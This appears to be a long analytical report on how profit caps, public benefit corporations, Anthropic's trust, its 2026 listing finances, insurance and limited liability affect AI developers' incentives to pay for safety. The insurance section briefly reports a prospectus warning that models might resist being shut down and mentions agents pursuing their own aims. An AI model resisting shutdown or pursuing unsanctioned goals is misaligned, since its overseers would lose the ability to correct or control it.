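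This result depends on the safety feature being a financial gamble, but many safety measures are closer to insurance. Suppose the same startup has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of being ruined by an accident, and a $10 million safety measure would remove the danger. The measure would raise the uncapped investor's average payout from $49.5 million to $50 million and the capped investor's from $45 million to $50 million, a gain ten times as large. A cap close to what investors expect to earn makes them dislike every kind of uncertainty, including the risk of a ruinous accident.

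Weiss's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a cap limits only what an investor earns from its stake, and many investors in AI companies have other ways to profit. They may want early access to the technology, or a large customer for their cloud services. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate investment arms in which only 11% put financial goals ahead of strategic ones. A cloud company may therefore still push for larger training runs after its stake has reached its cap.

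### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became one in 2025. Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Delaware law, which governs both companies, requires the directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit, but it does not require them to put the public first.

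The safety measure in the earlier example costs $20 billion and is worth $50 billion to society, but only $15 billion to the owners of a $1.5 trillion company. The directors of a public benefit corporation could buy it because the other $35 billion goes to outsiders. On the usual reading of Delaware law, directors of an ordinary corporation may help outsiders only as a way to make shareholders richer in the long run.

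In practice the difference is smaller. Weiss points out that directors of an ordinary company could defend the same purchase by saying that it would prevent lawsuits, bad publicity or strict regulation. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision by directors who informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. The special form therefore matters most to directors who want to say openly that they are buying a safety measure even though it will cost shareholders $5 billion. It may also matter if someone offers to buy the company for cash. Directors of an ordinary corporation generally have to consider only the shareholders when they respond to such an offer, while directors with a duty to balance shareholders' interests against other interests should find it easier to refuse a careless buyer.

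The law leaves directors just as free to refuse the safety measure. They meet their duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. A board that skipped the measure to keep up with a competitor would probably pass this test.

Very few people could challenge that decision in any case. As the blogger jeanne-s (2026) explains, only shareholders who own at least 2% of the company, or $2 million worth of its shares, can sue to enforce the public benefit, and they usually have a financial reason not to. Weiss cites critics of OpenAI's restructuring who found no reported case of such a suit in Delaware.

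A company's public purpose gives outsiders no legal claim against it. Someone injured by its AI system can sue for damages, as they could sue any other company, but cannot use the company's promise to benefit humanity to demand a safety measure beforehand. A public benefit corporation is otherwise subject to ordinary corporate law, so its shareholders keep their limited liability.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

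Because the law leaves so much to the directors, it matters who chooses them. In most companies, the shareholders do. In 2023, Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake that elects part of the company's board.

The trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the arrangement, explains that these shares would let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, a majority. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, the trustees would be able to elect three directors from May 2027, or eight months after Anthropic had raised $6 billion if that came sooner. Investors with preferred stock would elect one of the other two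 directors, and holders of common stock, mostly founders and employees, would elect the other.

The Class T shares give the trustees votes but, as The Information reports, no economic stake in the company. A trustee therefore gains nothing if a gamble makes Anthropic ten times as valuable. The trust was to have five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who would serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors could not simply vote them out.

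Having no financial stake removes a reason for trustees to take risks, but it does not give them a reason to prevent risks. Trustees lose no money if they approve careless directors, so Anthropic has to rely on their convictions, their concern for their reputations, and their legal duty to serve the trust's purpose, which is the same as the company's. Even that duty requires them to consider the shareholders' financial interests alongside everyone else's.

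It is also unclear who would make the trustees do their job. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, which serves a cause and has no such beneficiaries. Anthropic's lawyers said that the company could enforce the trust agreement, as could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. *Amoral Drift* calls this arrangement curious, because shareholders might sue trustees who hurt profits but would be unlikely to sue trustees who let the company do something dangerous but profitable.

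### The investors' power to override the trust

The original design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The lawyers described this as a failsafe that protected shareholders from the trustees. An investor might reasonably want that protection before giving control of the board to five people who have nothing to lose if the company fails.

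*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online critique, draws attention to the power of a supermajority of shareholders to change the trust, and to how little Anthropic had published about it. How easily the trust could be protected depends heavily on the size of the supermajority required. If changing the trust took 75% of the votes, anyone with more than 25% could block a change, and founders who believed in the mission might hold that many. If it took 60%, the trust's allies would need more than 40%. The trust's independence would then depend on who owned the voting shares, which can change each time a company raises money.

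The override could affect decisions even if nobody used it. Trustees might avoid an unpopular decision if they expected shareholders to strip them of their powers in response. But large investors might hesitate to be seen dismantling a safety measure that Anthropic had advertised, especially if doing so would upset its staff.

Weiss raises a different problem, that disinterested people may not make better decisions. A founder who has worked on a technology for years usually understands it much better than an outside director. The outsider might miss a technical danger, or block a safe product because they wrongly suspect the founder is motivated by money. This concern is more serious when the danger lies in how a model works than when it lies in the model's effects on society, which outsiders may understand just as well. Trustees can reduce the problem by selecting directors with the right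 technical knowledge, although the founders will still control much of the information those directors see.

### Founders who promise their wealth to charity

Some founders have also pledged to give away most of their wealth, but such a pledge does not necessarily make them less tempted by risky ways of getting richer.

The cautious founder with $100 million of company stock needed at least a 58% chance of success before she would risk it all to triple its value. If she has pledged 80% of her wealth, she will keep $20 million without the gamble and $60 million if it succeeds. Success would still triple what she keeps, so she still needs at least a 58% chance.

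She may be less cautious with the charitable share. A tenth house would matter less to her than her first, but the tenth million dollars of malaria treatment may save almost as many lives as the first million. If she cares only about how much she can give on average, she would accept the gamble at a 33% chance of success. Her pledge could then make her more willing to take risks, for the same reason that a nonprofit entitled to the profits above the cap might favour a gamble.

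A pledge does help when the founder would personally suffer from a disaster. If a shortcut would add $1 billion to her fortune but might kill her or destroy her reputation, she faces the same danger after the pledge but keeps only $200 million of the gain. The pledge therefore weakens her financial motive to take the risk, but not her wish to be first or her belief that a rival would be more dangerous.

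### Pressure from staff and suppliers

*Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from the wrong people. The title is a term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used for the tendency of listed companies to abandon social aims over time. In their account, a bidder offers to buy a company, planning to make it more profitable by dropping its principles. Each small shareholder knows that their decision will hardly affect the result, so they sell even if they would prefer the company to keep its principles. Boards that fear such an offer drop the principles before one is made.

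A private AI company has few small shareholders of this kind, but it depends on engineers and cloud suppliers who also own stakes in it. *Amoral Drift* calls them superstakeholders. Like other owners, these engineers gain when a risky strategy succeeds. OpenAI's employees sold shares in early 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the previous year.

Skilled employees can leave and a cloud supplier can refuse more computing power, whereas ordinary shareholders can only vote or sell. A board might therefore have the legal right to stop a project but be unable to run the company afterwards. The best-known case is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in 2023 and reversed the decision within days.

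Weiss shows that even a board that cared only about society might give in to this kind of pressure. In his example, the board can add a safety feature that raises a product's value to society by 10. The investor wants an immediate release without the feature and threatens to cut off funding, which would force the company to close.

| Product's value to society, without and with the feature | Board's choice without the threat | Board's choice under the threat | Loss to society |
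|---|---|---|---|
| −15 and −5 | Release nothing | Release nothing | 0 |
| −5 and 5 | Release with the feature | Release nothing | 5 |
| 5 and 15 | Release with the feature | Release without the feature | 10 |

In the bottom row, the board gives in because a less safe product is still better for society than no product. The investor can exploit this without corrupting anyone, but its threat is much weaker against a developer with large cash reserves.

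As one remedy, *Amoral Drift* considers paying employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. Such awards normally depend on results over about three years, but a dangerous flaw might take much longer to appear. Someone would also have to measure safety well enough to base pay on it. *Amoral Drift* suggests giving this job to an outside body similar to Anthropic's trust, because a board that had drifted from its mission could manipulate the measurements.

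The company could also issue a bond that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. Buying the $20 billion safety measure would leave the owners of the $1.5 trillion company $5 billion worse off, but they would buy it if skipping it meant repaying a $6 billion bond. The company could use the borrowed money to pay staff in cash instead of shares. But bondholders would lose their money whenever the company met those goals, so they would in effect be donors, and *Amoral Drift* doubts that there are enough of them.

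### The cost of raising money

Such restraint can also make it harder to raise money and hire people. In a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Weiss argues that these structures undo arrangements that startups normally use to attract investors and staff. Venture capitalists usually want a say in when a startup is sold, so investors may pay less for each share if trustees can block a sale. Founders may put less effort into a company if outsiders could remove them over a debatable safety question.

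A low profit cap is especially unattractive to a venture fund that expects most of its investments to fail. If 19 of a fund's 20 equal investments fail and the winner's return is capped at 20 times the investment, the fund can at most get its money back. Capped shares are also less attractive to employees if a competitor offers uncapped ones, so a company with a cap may have to pay higher salaries, which leaves less cash for research.

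Weiss thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could impose unusual terms that most startups could not, because their founders were famous and investors badly wanted to back them. Even a famous company loses bargaining power as it needs more money. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI's profit caps were gone by late 2025. Companies that keep such limits must compete for money and engineers with rivals that have none, and if the disadvantage is large enough, the less careful companies will grow faster.

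## How much of a catastrophe the owners of an AI firm would pay for

Limited liability distorts a company's safety decisions only if a disaster could cost more than its owners have to lose. Critics of the rule describe possible harms in the trillions of dollars, but the owners of the leading developers now have a trillion dollars or more at stake. Before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, Anthropic published many of the figures needed to compare the two amounts.

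The Tech Portal, citing the prospectus that Anthropic amended on 2 November, reports that the company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and had committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It puts Anthropic's value at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price of $83 a share, or about $1.5 trillion counting shares that could come from sources such as employees' options and convertible notes.

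Anthropic also expected to raise $84.6 billion after fees from its listing and a private sale of shares to business partners, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It then sold more shares, at a higher price, than that estimate assumed, so it probably had well over $200 billion afterwards.

The owners could lose the whole $1.1 trillion if a disaster ruined the company, but the victims could collect only from the $200 billion in reachable assets, meaning what the company and its insurers could pay afterwards.

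### Why victims could not collect the market value

Most of Anthropic's market value is franchise value, which depends on profits it has yet to make. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $16.96 billion. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might ban its models. Shareholders would then lose those future profits, but the money would not go to the victims.

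The share price can also fall a long way without any disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation* reports that they had closed at $81.90 by the following Tuesday. That fall wiped out roughly $390 billion of market value, but no money left the company. When its share price is high, Anthropic can raise cash by selling new shares, but it would find few buyers while it faced claims larger than its assets.

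Victims could collect more than the company's cash. A bankruptcy court might keep the company running and give the victims shares in it, or sell its models to a competitor. Either could be worth a great deal if customers still wanted the models, but would be worth much less if the models had caused the disaster and nobody knew how to fix them.

Victims might also be unable to seize the chips Anthropic uses, because someone with a claim against Anthropic generally can't take equipment that belongs to another company. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes a deal in which a new, separate company borrows money to buy chips and networking equipment from the chipmaker Broadcom, then leases them to Anthropic. An earlier deal financed another $35 billion of computing capacity. The arrangement resembles the way businesses keep assets out of victims' reach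 in LoPucki's account, although its purpose seems to be to borrow on better terms.

Some lenders would be paid before the victims. A group of banks has given Anthropic a $15 billion credit line, backed by guarantees and claims on its assets. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) explains that this backing would end if two of the three main rating agencies judged Anthropic's debt to be investment grade. The unused part of the credit line would do little to help victims, because banks can usually refuse to lend more to a company that is about to fail.

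Suppliers would compete with victims for the rest. If Anthropic stopped paying for computers it had promised to rent, the suppliers could claim damages for the lost payments, minus whatever they earned by renting the computers to someone else. Suppliers and victims rank equally in bankruptcy, so they would share the money in proportion to their claims.

Suppose Anthropic fails with $200 billion in assets, after drawing and spending the full credit line. The banks take $15 billion, leaving $185 billion. The table shows how much of this the victims would get.

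| Suppliers' unpaid claims | Victims get, after $300 billion of harm | Victims get, after $1 trillion of harm | Victims get, after $5 trillion of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $185 billion | $185 billion | $185 billion |
| $300 billion | $93 billion | $142 billion | $175 billion |
| $900 billion | $46 billion | $97 billion | $157 billion |

The suppliers matter most after a disaster of a few hundred billion dollars, when their claims could be larger than the victims'. After a $5 trillion disaster, the suppliers would take only a small part of the money, but the victims would still recover less than 4% of their losses.

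The bottom row is an extreme case because it assumes that the suppliers cannot rent the computers to anyone else, which they normally could. But if the disaster led governments to restrict the whole AI industry, other developers might not want the computers. The suppliers' claims would then be largest when the victims most needed the money.

### Whether the commitments bring back the conflict with lenders

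Jensen and Meckling showed that owners may gamble at their lenders' expense when a company has a lot of debt relative to its value. In mid-2026, Anthropic had little ordinary debt, only $6.2 billion of convertible notes owed to Amazon. Its commitments to suppliers are more than a hundred times as large.

These commitments are not quite like debts, because Anthropic will get computing power in return. If demand for AI keeps growing, that power may be worth more than it costs. The danger is that demand falls while the bills stay the same.

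Suppose Anthropic must pay $900 billion for computing that turns out to be worth only $400 billion, a loss of $500 billion. If its cash and the rest of its business were worth $500 billion, settling every contract immediately would leave the shareholders with nothing. They would then welcome almost any gamble, because suppliers and lenders would bear the loss if it failed.

Anthropic could not easily avoid the bills by using less computing. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the prospectus, found that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of its commitments at the time or would have to pay for them regardless of use. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it must pay Google the difference. But it can cancel most of its agreements with Elon Musk's AI company with 90 days' notice. Hindustan Times (2026)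 puts the cost of these agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, so the notice period would cost Anthropic roughly $9 billion.

The total is also uncertain. Anthropic raised it to $900.9 billion in an amendment on 10 November. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) points out that the earlier figure left out $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under contracts without a fixed price.

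But many of the payments are years away. *Anthropic's $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that about $70 billion falls due in the first year and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. If Anthropic's revenue stopped, its cash and the money from the listing would cover these bills for a little over two years, ignoring salaries and other costs. Its owners would therefore not yet gain from gambling with creditors' money, though a long slump in demand could change that.

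Lenders already take the risk of default seriously. Kroll, a smaller rating agency, rated Anthropic one notch below investment grade in June 2026, and bond fund managers expect the larger agencies to give similar ratings. Junior debt from deals that finance Anthropic's computers has traded at yields above 10%. Shareholders can value a company at more than a trillion dollars while lenders doubt that it will repay them, because lenders do not share in the profits if it becomes hugely successful.

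Some lenders and suppliers have also protected themselves by contract. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic may pay some of its lease bills by giving Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes. The interest rate is normally 9%, but rises to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions. In that case, Broadcom could also exchange the notes for shares at 85% of the market price.

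Terms like these protect the lender against a failing business, but they can also make caution more expensive. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and so missed the revenue conditions, the higher rate on the full $42 billion would cost it an extra $1.7 billion a year. That is only about a tenth of its quarterly revenue, so the extra interest alone would rarely determine whether it delayed a model. Losing revenue during the delay while still paying for computing would usually matter more.

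Lenders are also unlikely to make Anthropic more careful about harming strangers. In the $63 billion chip deal, Broadcom has agreed to cover the shortfall if the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount. If Anthropic stopped paying while the full $63 billion was outstanding and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay almost $26 billion. The senior lenders, who are owed about $43.5 billion, would get all their money back, so they have little reason to ask how well Anthropic tests its models. Broadcom has more reason to ask, since it could lose up to about $43 billion, but its loss depends on missed payments and the price of used chips, not on how many people a disaster hurts.

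Lenders would not charge extra for a risk of extinction either, because, as Mowshowitz remarks, Anthropic's stock and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. A high interest rate on Anthropic's debt therefore reflects doubts about its business and is almost no evidence of how dangerous its models are.

### OpenAI, Google and small developers

Less is known about what OpenAI could pay. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had about $300 million of insurance for new AI risks and was considering using some of its roughly $60 billion of investors' money to cover lawsuits. The full $60 billion would pay for a large accident, but only a little over 1% of a $5 trillion disaster. OpenAI raised that money to build and run AI systems, so it might have spent most of it before a disaster. A company's plan to insure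 itself gives victims no better claim than they already had, unless the company puts money for them in a separate account.

Alphabet, Google's parent, could probably pay victims a larger share of its market value than a company that only develops AI. After a disaster, people might stop using its Gemini models but keep using its search engine, and advertisers would keep paying to appear there. A court could then take the profits from search for years. Because a disaster in its AI business need not ruin Alphabet, its owners also have more reason to fear a large award.

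The victims would still have to win their case against a company in the group that had valuable assets. A parent company is a shareholder in its subsidiaries, so limited liability normally protects it too. If a thinly funded subsidiary had trained and released the model, victims might be unable to claim any of the search profits. The size of the group is therefore a poor guide to how much the owners would pay unless we know which of its companies a court would hold responsible.

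A small developer has much less to lose. Suppose investors value it at $5 billion, of which $1 billion is cash, and it rents all its computers. Its owners would lose at most $5 billion in a disaster, and victims might recover only the $1 billion in cash. A $10 billion accident would do twice as much harm as the most its owners could lose. Such a company might be less able than Anthropic to build a very dangerous model, but limited liability would start to matter for it in accidents far smaller than a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

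### What insurers will cover

Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist being shut down, and that the company could face lawsuits over the harm they cause. Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely a disaster is, since companies selling shares commonly list a wide range of risks. Finance professor Jay Ritter makes this point in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

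National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's statement that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic adds that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI risks on reasonable terms, or at all, which would leave it with "potentially significant uninsured losses".

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to do so. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion would apply to any claim resulting from any use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability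 policies across 49 states. A filing only allows an insurer to use an exclusion, and few policies contain one so far.

These exclusions affect businesses that use AI as well as its developers. Suppose an AI agent's mistake at a logistics company injures a driver. The driver might sue the logistics company because it is easier to reach than the developer, then find that the company's insurer will not pay. Bloomberg Law notes that some exclusions cover any claim "arising out of" AI output, which could include an injury in which AI played only a minor part.

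Special AI insurance policies fill some of the gaps, but they may not cover the failures that worry people most. Some apply only to a named model used for a stated purpose, and some exclude systems whose decisions the customer cannot explain. One policy defines AI as a system that pursues "human-defined objectives". An insurer might use that wording to reject a claim about an agent that had started pursuing its own aims.

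Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because an error in one widely used AI model could hurt thousands of customers on the same day. House fires are easier to insure because they mostly happen independently, so premiums on the houses that don't burn pay for those that do. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could handle a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. At $400 million each, 1,000 claims would total $400 billion, more than Anthropic has in cash.

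For now, insurance adds very little to what victims of a catastrophe could collect. OpenAI's $300 million of cover equalled half a percent of its investors' money. Trout and Weil both favour compulsory insurance, but that would need someone willing to sell it, and private insurers are mostly becoming less willing.

### How much harm lies beyond the owners' losses

Even if some disasters could cost more than $1 trillion, the owners would bear nearly all the expected harm as long as such disasters are extremely rare compared with accidents costing a few billion. If they are only somewhat rarer, most of the expected harm could fall on other people.

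A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that accidents doing at least $1 billion of harm follow a power law, so that the chance that one of them does more than x billion dollars of harm is

x^(−a).

The exponent a measures how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. Accidents ten times as large are a hundred times as rare if the exponent is 2, but only about 13 times as rare if it is 1.1. Statisticians say the second distribution has a heavier tail.

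The average harm from one of these accidents is a/(a − 1) billion dollars, provided that a is greater than 1. If the owners can lose W billion dollars, the average harm beyond that amount is W^(1 − a)/(a − 1) billion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of expected harm that the owners would not bear:

(1/a)(1/W)^(a − 1).

The table gives this share for owners with different amounts to lose. The $4 trillion column stands for a large parent company.

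| Exponent | How many $1 billion accidents for each $1 trillion one | Share beyond $5 billion | Share beyond $200 billion | Share beyond $1 trillion | Share beyond $4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2,000 | 77% | 54% | 46% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 32,000 | 30% | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.01% |

With an exponent of 2, a trillion-dollar company's owners would bear almost all the expected harm, so limited liability would hardly affect their general spending on safety. With an exponent of 1.1, they would escape nearly half the harm, and even owners with four times as much to lose would escape 40%. The small developer's owners would escape at least a tenth of the harm in every row.

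The same formula gives the share of harm for which victims could recover compensation. If they could collect only $200 billion, 54% of expected harm would go uncompensated at an exponent of 1.1. The owners would still be somewhat more careful than that figure suggests, because they could lose $1 trillion.

These shares apply to a precaution that makes every accident less likely by the same proportion. They are too high for a precaution that helps only in disasters too large for the company to survive. Accidents that do more than W of harm do a/(a − 1) times W on average, which for the three exponents in the table is 11, 3 or 2 times what the owners can lose. The owners would therefore count only 9%, 33% or 50% of the benefit of such a precaution. These percentages do not depend on W, so the owners of a trillion-dollar company would undervalue the precaution as badly as the owners of a small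 one, though it would take a much larger disaster to bankrupt their company.

The model also needs a limit at the top. With an exponent of 1.1, much of the average comes from disasters that would do more damage than the world economy could suffer. If no disaster could do more than $100 trillion of harm, the share beyond $1 trillion would fall from 46% to 24%. With an exponent of 1.5 it would barely change. (A dollar limit cannot represent extinction.)

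Nobody has measured the exponent for AI, and estimating it from accidents would be slow and would require many catastrophes to happen first. Suppose the world had suffered 100 AI accidents that each did at least $1 billion of harm, and we estimated an exponent of 1.5 from their sizes. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.15, so the true exponent could easily be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8. The share of harm beyond $1 trillion could then be anywhere from 21% (at an exponent of 1.2) to 0.2% (at 1.8).

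Smaller accidents would provide more data. A thousand of them, with the same estimate of 1.5, would narrow the range to between about 1% and 4%. But they help only if the pattern among small accidents continues among large ones. A chatbot that invents a discount fails very differently from an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, so records of the first kind of failure may be no use for estimating how often to expect the second.

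Counts of AI incidents are less useful than records of what each incident cost, what caused it and how far it spread before someone stopped it. It would also help to know how many hospitals, banks and power companies rely on the same model, because linked failures could make very large losses more common than researchers would estimate from separate accidents. There may be no useful series of smaller accidents for attacks with biological weapons, so researchers would have to estimate the chance that an attacker completes each step.

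To estimate what victims could collect, we would also need to know which companies own the chips and models, which creditors are paid first, and how much suppliers could recover by renting their computers to others. Insurers would normally gather some of the accident data from the claims they pay. If they exclude AI from their policies, they will have fewer claims to learn from, and it will take longer to find out whether they could cover the risk.

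## Whether firms take more risk when others bear the losses

Managers of AI firms may not take more risk even if strangers would bear most of the harm from a disaster. They may worry about their reputations, or follow the habits of their industry without working out who would bear the losses. Economists have tested whether firms in other industries take more risk when others bear the losses, often by finding a law or court ruling that changed who bore a loss and comparing the firms it affected with similar firms it did not. Nobody appears to have published such a study of AI developers.

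### Pollution after a Supreme Court ruling

The closest test concerns companies that could leave the public to pay for cleaning up their pollution. Under the US Superfund law of 1980, the government can make the owner or operator of a polluted site pay for the cleanup, which costs an average of $43 million for the worst sites. If the site belongs to a subsidiary that has run out of money, the government may try to collect from the parent company.

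Before 1998, federal courts in some regions made parent companies pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution if they controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to control it. Courts in other regions made them pay only if they had abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests and held that a parent is liable only if it abused the corporate form or ran the polluting plant itself.

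In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) compared plants in regions where parent companies gained protection with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. The main estimates compare plants that share a parent and use the same chemicals, so company-wide policy changes should not distort them. After the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the newly protected plants relative to the others. At plants with publicly traded parents, it rose by about 17%.

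Several details suggest that the ruling caused the increase. Akey and Appel found no increase at plants that had no parent company and so gained no protection from the ruling. They also found no clear change in air or water pollution, which Superfund cleanups mostly do not cover. The increase came from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, and so were less likely to be able to pay for a cleanup.

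The plants also cut back on pollution-reducing changes to their production processes by 15% to 17%, while output and employment stayed almost the same. So the companies seem to have saved money on precautions without expanding. An AI developer could do the same by testing its models less while training just as many.

The ruling had a stronger effect where the parent company was close to financial distress and where executives' pay depended more on the volatility of the share price. Both results fit the theory, but Akey and Appel caution that the plants in these groups also differed in other ways.

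### A different way to count the pollution

The finding that pollution increased depends heavily on the statistical method. In nearly 85% of the observations, a plant released none of a given chemical into the ground, while a few plants released very large amounts. Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of pounds released plus one, because zero has no logarithm. *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance* (Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw, 2022) shows that this common method can get even the direction of an effect wrong.

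Suppose one plant's pollution rises from zero to 10 pounds while another's falls from 100,000 pounds to 90,000. Total pollution falls by 10%. But the logarithm rises by 2.4 at the first plant and falls by only 0.1 at the second, so the average logarithm rises, and a researcher might conclude that pollution had increased.

Cohn and colleagues recommend Poisson regression, which estimates the proportional change in the average amount and can handle zeros. They applied several methods to Akey and Appel's data. In the table, a positive estimate means more pollution after the ruling. An estimate less than about twice its standard error, which measures its uncertainty, could easily be due to chance.

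| Method | Observations | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 501,259 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| Original method, only the observations that Poisson regression can use | 182,454 | 0.118 | 0.046 |
| Ordinary logarithms, leaving out every zero | 61,510 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
| Poisson regression | 182,454 | −0.050 | 0.138 |

The Poisson estimate is a 5% fall in pollution, but it is very imprecise. The range within two standard errors of it runs from a fall of about 28% to a rise of about 25%, so the data are compatible with Akey and Appel's result, with no effect, and with a substantial fall.

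Cohn and colleagues re-estimated only the simplest of Akey and Appel's models, which does not adjust for changes at each parent company or in the use of each chemical. Their criticism also does not apply to the finding about precautions, because Akey and Appel recorded only whether a plant had taken a measure and so did not need logarithms. Akey and Appel's study is therefore fairly good evidence that companies neglect precautions when the law protects them from the consequences, but weak evidence about how much more they pollute.

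### Leaving the dangerous work to small firms

A company can also avoid liability by handing its dangerous work to a firm that could not pay damages. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied workplace hazards that cause disease many years after exposure. By the time the workers fall ill, a small supplier may have closed and paid its profits to its owners, whereas a large company that had done the work itself would still be there to sue.

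Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. But small firms enter an industry for many reasons, such as cheaper equipment or a general fashion for buying parts from outside suppliers, so a count of new firms cannot show which ones exist to keep assets away from victims.

A later study only partly supports them. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, compared US states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. They found that strict liability made accidental releases less frequent and less severe, after allowing for the possibility that states with worse pollution were more likely to adopt it. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number did not necessarily grow.

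Large chemical companies may also use their own subsidiaries for this purpose. Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports that each additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. A parent might put its dirtiest plants under more layers without making them any dirtier, so this association doesn't show that the layers increase emissions.

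Training a frontier model is too expensive for a small supplier, but a developer could license its model to a thinly funded company that runs it in a hospital or a power station, and let that company face the first lawsuits. Ringleb and Wiggins's evidence therefore seems more relevant to how companies will use AI than to how they will develop it.

### Companies that discover an old liability

Gormley and Matsa (2011), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals that scientists later identified as causing cancer. They found that these companies, especially the financially weak ones, tended to buy large businesses in unrelated industries that produced a lot of cash. Owners who are worried about a large claim should instead want to keep new assets away from the company that owes it.

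Issuing shares to buy another business can hurt existing shareholders when a company might owe more than it owns. Suppose a company has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of owing its workers 300. Its shares are worth 90, since the shareholders keep the 100 nine times out of ten. The company then sells new shares for 200 and uses the money to buy another business at a fair price. If the workers win their claim, they now collect 300 instead of 100. All the shares together are worth 270. The new shares must be worth the 200 their buyers paid, so the original shares fall from 90 to 70. This loss of 20 equals the rise in the workers' expected payout, from 10 to 30.

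Share prices fell when companies announced these purchases, but overpaying for the new business would also lower them. Gormley and Matsa conclude that the managers were mainly protecting themselves, since a bigger, more varied company is less likely to fail. The purchases were also related to how well outsiders could supervise the managers and how many shares the managers held.

This is evidence against the idea that managers reliably gamble at the expense of the people they might injure. But the workers had already been exposed, and no purchase could undo that. The study therefore shows how managers respond to an existing liability, and provides little evidence of how much they would have spent to prevent it. An AI developer is in a similar position when it learns that a model it released months ago has a dangerous flaw.

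### Bankers and their wives' property

The managers in these studies mostly spent other people's money, but Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied bankers whose own families stood to lose, in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old law, a woman's property generally passed to her husband when she married, so his creditors could take it. New laws let married women keep their own property, but this protected only the families of bankers who married after the laws passed.

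If a husband and wife each brought $10,000 to the marriage, the failure of his bank could cost the couple $20,000 under the old law but only $10,000 under the new one. So two bankers in the same town could have different amounts at stake only because one had married a few years later.

Koudijs and colleagues found that banks whose managers married after a new law protected wives' property borrowed more relative to their capital. These banks made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to admit their losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were greatest where the law had protected the most property. This makes it less likely, though still possible, that the differences arose only because the later-married bankers were younger or less experienced. A banker who planned to take risks might also have had more reason to marry a rich woman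 once the law protected her money.

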